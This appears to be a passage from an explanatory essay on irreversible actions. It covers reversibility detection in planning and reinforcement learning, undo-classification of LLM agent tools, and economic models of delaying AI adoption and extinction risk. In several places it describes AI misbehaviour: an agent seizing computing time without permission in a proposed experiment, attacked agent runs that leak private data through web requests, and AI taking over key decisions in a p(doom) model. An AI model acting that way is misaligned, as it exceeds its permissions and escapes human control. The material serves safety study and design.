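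The claims about resources need a different test. Experimenters could let an agent choose between buying computing time and taking it without permission, and vary the price, the chance that taking it succeeds and the penalty if it fails. The model of force and trade predicts that the agent will switch from taking to buying as the price falls. An agent that never takes the computing time, even when taking it is free and certain to succeed, must care about something the model leaves out, such as whether it has permission.

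## Whether an agent can tell beforehand that an action cannot be undone

An agent that resists deletion but accepts a ten-minute pause must be able to tell which it faces. It needs similar knowledge about its own actions. A penalty for closing off options works only if the agent can predict which options an action will close off. If it must ask before doing anything irreversible, it has to recognize that an action is irreversible before taking it.

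When an agent tries to detect irreversible actions, both misses and false alarms matter. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them irreversible, and asks for approval whenever a detector flags an action. If the detector catches 90% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the agent asks nearly 60 times, and only nine of those requests concern an irreversible action. The person answering may stop reading the requests carefully, and the agent takes the tenth irreversible action without asking.

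No detector would have helped at the two doors, because the agent could see no difference between them. To recognise an irreversible action, an agent needs a model of how its actions work, experience of similar actions, or a label that somebody attached in advance.

### Searching for a way back

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Planners usually describe a state as a list of facts. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the agent can take the action, and effects, which are the changes the action makes to the state. An action is reversible in a given state if some later sequence of actions restores that state exactly.

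Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007), in *On Reversing Actions*, point out that undoing an action differs from ordinary planning because the planner generally doesn't know which state it has to return to. Suppose a robot sets a lamp to "on". To restore the earlier state, the robot should switch the lamp off if it was off before, and do nothing if it was already on. But the lamp is now on in both cases, so a robot that kept no record can't tell which plan to use.

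*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) calls an action uniformly reversible if a single "reverse plan" undoes it no matter what state the agent was in when it took the action.

| Action | Way back |
|---|---|
| Load a parcel onto a truck | Unload it, whatever else is true |
| Set a lamp to "on" | Depends on whether the lamp was already on |
| Leave through a door that locks itself | Unlock it, but only if the robot has the key |
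| Burn a letter | None |

*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier result about when one reverse plan is enough for every state. The action and its reverse plan must involve only facts that the action's precondition settles. Setting the lamp to "on" fails this test because the robot can do it whether the lamp is on or off, and the result is the same either way. If the robot could take the action only when the lamp was off, switching the lamp off would always undo it. A designer can therefore make some actions easier to undo by giving them stricter preconditions.

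Deciding whether an action is reversible can be as hard as planning. Morak and colleagues use a construction that amounts to adding two moves to any puzzle. One move takes the pieces out of their box and sets up the puzzle, and the other puts them back but is allowed only when the puzzle is solved. The set-up move is reversible exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always judge reversibility could also tell which puzzles are solvable.

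Deciding whether an action can be undone is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve the problem with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. A world described by thirty yes-or-no facts already has about a billion possible states. Limiting the search to short reverse plans doesn't make it as easy as finding a short ordinary plan, because a test of reversibility may have to cover many starting states instead of one.

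Reversibility is harder still to test when outcomes are uncertain. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) calls an action weakly reversible if the agent might get back to the state it started from, and strongly reversible if it can keep trying until it does, whatever happens on the way. Testing for weak reversibility is again PSPACE-complete. Testing for strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so every method takes exponential time in some cases.

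The 2026 paper also covers general types of action, such as loading any parcel onto any truck. No program can decide in every case whether such an action can be undone from an arbitrary set of starting states, which a modeller can describe with any sentence of first-order logic. If the set of objects is fixed, a program can always decide this, but it may need exponential memory. The strictest question, whether one plan undoes the action from every state, is easier (PSPACE-complete). The action's precondition must then contain everything relevant, so a planner can check one parcel and one truck and apply the answer to all of them.

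These results describe the worst cases, and many everyday actions are easy to check. Eiter and colleagues propose building a library of reverse plans in advance, so that an agent can look one up. The answers still depend on the accuracy of the agent's model. If an agent posts a message and its model leaves out the people who might read it, the planner will find that deleting the message restores the earlier state, even if someone has already read it.

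### Learning which state comes first

An agent without a model of its environment can estimate from experience whether an action is reversible. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed training a classifier to predict which of two observations came first. If a broken vase always appears after a whole one, the action that breaks it is probably irreversible. Walking between a hall and a room is probably reversible if each appears first about half the time. The order of events supplies the training signal, so nobody has to label the actions.

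However, the order in which observations appear reflects an agent's habits as well as its abilities. A robot that always walks from the hall to room A and stays there sees the hall first every time, so the walk looks as irreversible as breaking a vase. *Learning to Undo* makes this criticism, though its own score has a similar flaw because it also counts how often the agent returned. A visible clock also makes every action look irreversible, because the classifier can use it to put any two observations in order.

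*POLAR* mentions another learned estimate, introduced by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2017. The agent trains a second policy, the reset policy, to return it to its starting conditions, and estimates how well that policy would do from each state. If the estimate is low, the agent should not go further. This method measures whether the agent can get back, rather than whether it usually does, but only with the skills it has learned so far, so a robot that cannot yet climb stairs will treat going down them as irreversible.

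All these estimates need examples. An agent that has never seen anything break has no reason to expect that a vase can break, and it may have to break something to learn that breaking is possible.

### An undo button for the cliff

In *Learning to Undo*, the learner reduces the reward for actions that it estimates to be hard to reverse. The paper adds a second mechanism, called rollback, in which the program puts the agent back in its previous state when a step turns out much worse than expected.

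The experiments use two small simulated environments. In one, the agent crosses a 4 by 12 grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which returns it to the start. In the other, a taxi delivers a passenger on a 5 by 5 grid, with a 10-point penalty for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. The table gives averages per episode over 100,000 episodes.

| Learner | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
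|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −400 | 2.2 | −1,653 | 110 |
| Reversibility estimate only | −428 | 2.4 | −1,686 | 112 |
| Rollback only | −175 | 0.004 | −552 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −180 | 0.004 | −567 | 0.07 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement, as the paper acknowledges. The learned estimate did slightly worse than plain Q-learning when used alone, and adding it to rollback slightly reduced the reward. The best initial estimate also differed between environments, so an agent in an unfamiliar one wouldn't know which to use. In the cliff environment it was best to assume at first that almost nothing was reversible, and in the taxi environment that almost everything was.

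Rollback doesn't seem to have taught the agents to avoid mistakes either. With rollback alone, the program cancelled 2.4 steps per episode on the cliff and 110 in the taxi, close to the number of mistakes that plain Q-learning made. For the full method, the reported rewards match the other reported figures, to within rounding, if a cancelled step carries no penalty, not even the usual 1 point.

The method therefore works where an undo command exists, as in a simulator that can restore any earlier state. Even without that command, a fall in this simulation only sends the agent back to the start, but a robot beside a real cliff would need to recognise the danger before stepping off.

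### The agent's memory and the outside world

Software often has an undo command, which makes rollback more promising for language models that work through other programs. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes a request while an agent is carrying it out. They separate the agent's context, which is the information it has gathered and its reasoning so far, from the state of the outside world. The agent can always return its context to an earlier point by deleting the later text. But if it has sent an email, this only deletes its record of sending it, and it may send the email again.

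Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the outside world.

| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
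| Irreversible | Has no affordable compensation | Deleting the only copy of some data |

"Idempotent" is an unfortunate name, because in computing it normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Setting a lamp to "on" is idempotent in that sense, but it can still change the world the first time. The idea of compensation comes from a 1987 database technique called the saga pattern, in which each step of a long transaction has a matching step that makes up for it.

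Zhai and colleagues prove that if a new request conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, the agent can't avoid the cost of compensation, and if it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. Both claims follow directly from the definitions. The practical advice is more useful. Better planning can't undo a sent email, so designers should build tools that let agents reverse their actions, and arrange tasks so that irreversible steps come late.

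They also propose measuring a task by the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes. If nine out of ten tools do, they conclude that we should expect at least a tenth of the agent's steps to carry unavoidable costs. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. If the tenth tool sends email, the agent might never use it or might use it at every step.

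When a request changes, their algorithm returns the agent to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. But the tools were simulated and already labelled by class, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could work out the classes itself.

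### Labels for 536 tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to supply such labels for real software by classifying 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other programs.

| Class | What the agent can do afterwards | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed | Act freely | 333 |
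| R1 | Restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | Reach an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recover only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Neither recall the effect nor compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 |

A tool belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A tool the system doesn't recognise goes into R4, which triggers a request for approval.

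Some developers already mark their tools with simple hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118, or about a quarter. In 61 of those cases, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. In 20 of the 61, the hints would let the agent proceed without approval where the labels would not. The hints also cannot express compensation, so they could never match an R2 label.

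These differences don't show which set is right, since the labels are themselves drafts made with AI help. One of the two authors rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. The sample contained all 31 tools labelled R1, yet the reviewer gave that rating to only two. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this was not an independent review and that the match rate doesn't measure accuracy. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's description may not reveal.

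An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has read private data could leak it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a guard that reclassifies calls once the agent has read something. Any call that could send data out is then treated as R4, unless its destination is on an approved list.

In a test on recorded runs, some of which contained attacks, the guard flagged the harmful action in all 29 runs where one could be identified. A rule based only on whether a call reads or writes flagged it in 18. All 11 additional detections came from treating web visits as possible leaks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule. Because the runs were recordings, the test couldn't show how an agent would have behaved after a refusal.

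### One undo command, several results

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the recovery methods their labels rely on. They saved a copy of a file, let an agent edit the file, and then restored the saved version. This worked every time if nobody had changed the file after the agent. If a colleague had edited another paragraph in the meantime, restoring the saved version erased that edit too. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person.

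In Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, saving a new version is called a commit. The draft labels put commits in R1 because a standard command moves the project back by one version. The command worked after an ordinary commit. If the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command lost the record that a merge had been under way. If a colleague had made another commit since, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's mistake in place.

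Whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a browser tab depended on the page and the browser. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

The colleague's edits also show that the earlier state may be the wrong target. People want the file as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, including everyone else's later work. Research on measuring side effects calls these two targets the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline. An agent that restores its saved copy uses the starting-state baseline, so it also undoes changes it didn't make.

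Recovery also depends on whether someone kept the right records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found that researchers had given more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering from errors in it.

### Grading the way back

*POLAR* replaces classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before an agent changes anything, the program searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the change, using a hand-written list of which tools reverse or compensate for which. A step with an exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensable step scores less according to the expected loss, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets its lowest step score. Steps scoring 1, 0.855 and 0.81 give 0.81, which just passes the threshold of 0.80, and adding one irreversible step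 lowers the sequence's score to 0.

Using the weakest step's score means that many safe steps can't offset one disastrous step, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten bookings that each have a cancellation fee score the same as one. The people who write the list also choose the weights, so the score records their judgement on a finer scale than five classes would, but that judgement is no better supported.

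*POLAR* tested the guard with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. For one small model on the airline tasks, a version of the guard that accepted only exact inverses raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so the restricted version blocked almost every change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that searching for a way to undo an action is better than refusing to act.

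In the shop, the guard often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have wanted. An action can be hard to reverse and still be the right thing to do. The experiments also never ran the undo sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

### Compensation and reversal

An agent can sometimes tell from the type of action alone whether it can be undone. Reading a local file doesn't change its contents, and no command can make a stranger forget a message. For most actions between these extremes, the agent also has to know the circumstances. It can check some of them before acting, such as whether a backup exists and whether it has permission to restore it. But it can't check whether a colleague will edit the file an hour later. It can therefore establish beforehand only that the action would be reversible if nothing else changed, and other changes become more likely the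 longer it waits to undo the action.

Somebody also has to judge whether compensation is enough. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's flight by mistake and gets her a full refund. If she can take another flight that afternoon at the same price, she has lost very little. If she misses her sister's wedding, the refund doesn't make up for it, though the airline's records look the same in both cases. The systems described here leave this judgement to the agent's user or to whoever writes the labels, who may not be the person who bears the loss. A correction sent after a salary list is leaked may satisfy the sender but not the people whose salaries are now known.

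If the traveller can take the afternoon flight, the agent's mistake is recoverable even though it can't restore her original booking. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, by contrast, the agent restored the database exactly to its original state but lost data. The agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table, which deleted the row too. A rule that required only an exact inverse would have stopped the agent from cancelling the flight but allowed it to delete the row.

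## Whether delay keeps options open

An agent that can't tell whether an action is reversible is often better off waiting. People give the same advice about new technology, saying that society should hold back while nobody knows whether its harms can be undone. The owner of the wild site gained by waiting, but only because she could still develop it later and, in the meantime, learned its value and lost nothing permanent.

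Waiting is worth 23 to the site's developer and developing at once is worth 20, so a small change in the conditions can make developing at once the better choice. If someone else might take the site first and leave her with nothing, she should wait only if her chance of keeping it is above 20/23, or about 87%. If no news will arrive, waiting is worth only 18, so she should develop at once. She should also develop at once if the building is a clinic and the deaths of patients before it opens count as a loss of more than 3. People who disagree about delaying AI often disagree about which of these conditions hold.

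### Adopting a technology sector by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Their main example is generative AI. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its quality. Each of these sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers the damage forever.

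Society learns just by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year, so each year without one lowers μ, the probability that one is coming at all. In the main numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. By Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

A planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

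yearly gain in output > μ × λ × η × L,

where L is the present value of what the sector would lose by being stuck. The right-hand side is the expected loss per year from having switched. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner should switch each sector as soon as the new technology produced more than the old. The case for delay in this model therefore depends entirely on irreversibility.

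With η at one half and damage of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster progress makes the technology more useful, but it also makes the damage grow faster. Solving the condition for the least harmful sectors shows that the faster technology should start to spread after about nine years instead of 18, even though it takes longer to reach every sector.

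If the damage is instead smaller than the new technology's output, using the technology is worthwhile for a sector in the long run even after a disaster, so being stuck with it is a recoverable mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption can still be best in this case, but that faster progress is a reason to adopt faster.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector can correct this. If regulators cannot set such taxes, they can still improve outcomes by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

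### Learning by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only by using the technology.

The model has two periods. In this example, full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also does damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. With laboratory research, the chance is 50% regardless of adoption. An optimistic planner puts the chance that AI is harmful at 30%, so full adoption is worth 0.1 on average in the first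 period. A pessimistic planner puts it at 35%, so full adoption is worth −0.05. The table shows the share of the economy that each planner should allow to adopt AI in the first period.

| Planner | Learns nothing | Learns from a laboratory | Learns from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, adoption reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pessimist, adoption reversible | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Optimist, adoption irreversible | 100% | 0 | 59% |
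| Pessimist, adoption irreversible | 0 | 0 | 46% |

Learning gives the optimist a reason to hold back only if adoption is irreversible. Learning by doing gives the pessimist a reason to adopt, accepting an expected loss at first to find out whether AI is safe. This is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 49% when adoption is reversible, or about 37% when it is irreversible. Both limits follow from the model's payoffs, but the formulas printed in the manuscript give higher ones.

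The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans points out that regulators already screen drugs and building designs before use, and that this works when the product behaves in the world as it did in the test. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects once everyone uses it. For harms like this, the planner might learn little from a pause without any use.

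### A speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a case in which a regulator can learn in both ways but knows less than the firm it regulates. In each period the firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Scaling up increases the benefit if the technology is good and the harm if it is bad. The firm is more willing to take risks than society because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

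The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself. It then forbids the firm to go above that path, and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm has learned and however much it likes risk. The firm may go slower, but because it likes risk more than society does, it will do so only when its private information makes the slower path better for society too. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

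In this model, a high level of a bad technology is a trap because the level never falls and a bad technology stays bad, so the harm continues in every later period. There is no single absorbing state, since a bad technology does not end the world.

In an extension, a bad technology can become good, for example through safety research or new laws. This may take longer at higher levels. The firm still can't undo its scaling, but the mistake may now be recoverable. Waiting now also gives the remedies time to work, and the speed limit's guarantee still holds once the regulator accounts for this. If the level could fall, there would be less reason to limit it in advance, because the regulator could order the firm to scale back after bad news.

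### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. Extinction is an absorbing state. In the simplest case, the planner knows the risk from the start and so learns nothing by waiting.

*At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes a case in which AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. People with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

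A short calculation gives the same figures. Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year for as long as people use AI, and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + 0.1T after T years, and the chance that people survive to live it is e^(−0.01T). The product of the two is highest at T = 40, when consumption has risen about 55-fold and the accumulated risk is 33%.

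The answer is very different if extra consumption loses its value faster. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − e^(−0.1T), which stays below 7 however rich people become. They should then stop using AI after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones therefore describes models with a risk aversion of 2 or more as "quite conservative" about trading consumption for existential risk.

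Saving lives can justify a larger gamble even for people who care little about extra consumption. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year, AI would halve it, and people discount the future by a further 1% a year. AI would then raise the value of their remaining life from 1/0.02, or 50 years, to 1/0.015, or about 67. Even with no gain in consumption, they should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%. Jones finds a similar figure for people with a relative risk aversion of 3.

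This calculation treats dying of cancer and dying in a catastrophe as the same loss. They may be the same to the person who dies, but a population can recover from individual deaths by having children, and it can't recover from extinction. For this reason, Growiec and Prettner (2026) suggest in *The Economics of p(doom)* that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths.

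### When the catastrophe is not final

Growiec and Prettner examine AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that if such AI takes over the main decisions, people can't take them back. Their probability of doom is

p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄],

where p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that goals which were right at first go wrong later without correction. If each is one half, the result is about 19%.

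Extinction is an absorbing state in this model, with zero utility from then on. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the utility of living people is 1 − 1/C, where C is their consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. People at ten times subsistence have a utility of 0.9, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 1, so they should refuse any single gamble with more than a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Log utility has no upper bound, so enough growth can outweigh a much larger risk. Even with log utility, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

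One of their scenarios might not be final. The AI that runs the economy stops working, and people have to rebuild with whatever they still know how to use, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. If the future after such a collapse is worth half as much as the present way of life, the highest acceptable risk in the example rises from 10% to about 18%.

The difference is far greater without discounting. An endless future then has infinite value, while one that ends has only finite value, so no amount of growth can justify certain extinction later. A collapse followed by full recovery would be a finite loss from an infinite total, much like the driver's detour under the average criterion.

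### What waiting can cost

Delay can also do permanent harm, because people who die before a technology arrives never benefit from it, even if humanity adopts it later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a five-year delay would lead to 150 million more deaths, equal to about 1.9% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only those people and treating every death alike, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.9 percentage points. If future generations count too, a smaller reduction is enough.

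A cautious developer may also lose its lead. Suppose its system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if released now and a 3% chance after another year of safety work, while a careless rival's system has a 20% chance. If the first system released determines the outcome, waiting lowers the risk only if the rival has less than about a 12% chance of releasing first. Growiec and Prettner are pessimistic about agreements to prevent such races, and argue that one reached within the United States would fail if China and others didn't cooperate.

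A weakness of this argument is that every developer can regard itself as the careful one, and if they all act on it, nobody waits. The argument also works only if releasing first stops the rival. If the rival will release its own system a year later anyway, the careful developer has added a 5% risk without removing the 20% one.

Finally, other people's choices may become entrenched while a cautious group waits. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, one design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. A group that held back could still choose the safer design, but this would help little if everyone else had settled on the other one. Gans suggests funding several designs early, even if only one is in wide use, which keeps a choice open by acting rather than waiting.

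Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies similar reasoning to single firms. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, notes that a later decision counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to make it. A small pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

### Four combinations

The wild site shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose the owner's permit to develop expires if she doesn't use it at once. Waiting is then worth only 18, as it was under the contract that forbade development forever. The table compares developing now with waiting, assuming she will learn the site's value before the second period.

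| | Delay is reversible: she can develop later | Delay is irreversible: her permit expires |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption is reversible** | Develop now, and undo it if the site proves valuable (33 against 23) | Develop now, with more to lose by waiting (33 against 18) |
| **Adoption is irreversible** | Wait for the information (20 against 23) | Choose the better average, since later news cannot help (20 against 18) |

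Waiting is best in only one of the four cases. In the other three, the best choice depends partly on the numbers. If the site might be worth 44 instead of 36 when left wild, keeping it wild would be worth 22 on average, and she should let the permit expire if she couldn't undo the development. Reversible adoption isn't always worth trying at once either. Gans's pessimist with a laboratory waits for the laboratory's results, because early use would bring an expected loss and provide no extra information.

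Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for gradual adoption belongs in the bottom-left cell, since a sector that waits loses some output but can switch later. Those who stress deaths or careless rivals place AI in the right-hand column. Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that the idea of buying time to develop safeguards is widespread among leading AI developers. Whether a slowdown would buy that time depends on these disputed assumptions. A binding agreement among rivals would let a careful developer wait without losing its lead, but it would not help the people who die before the technology arrives.
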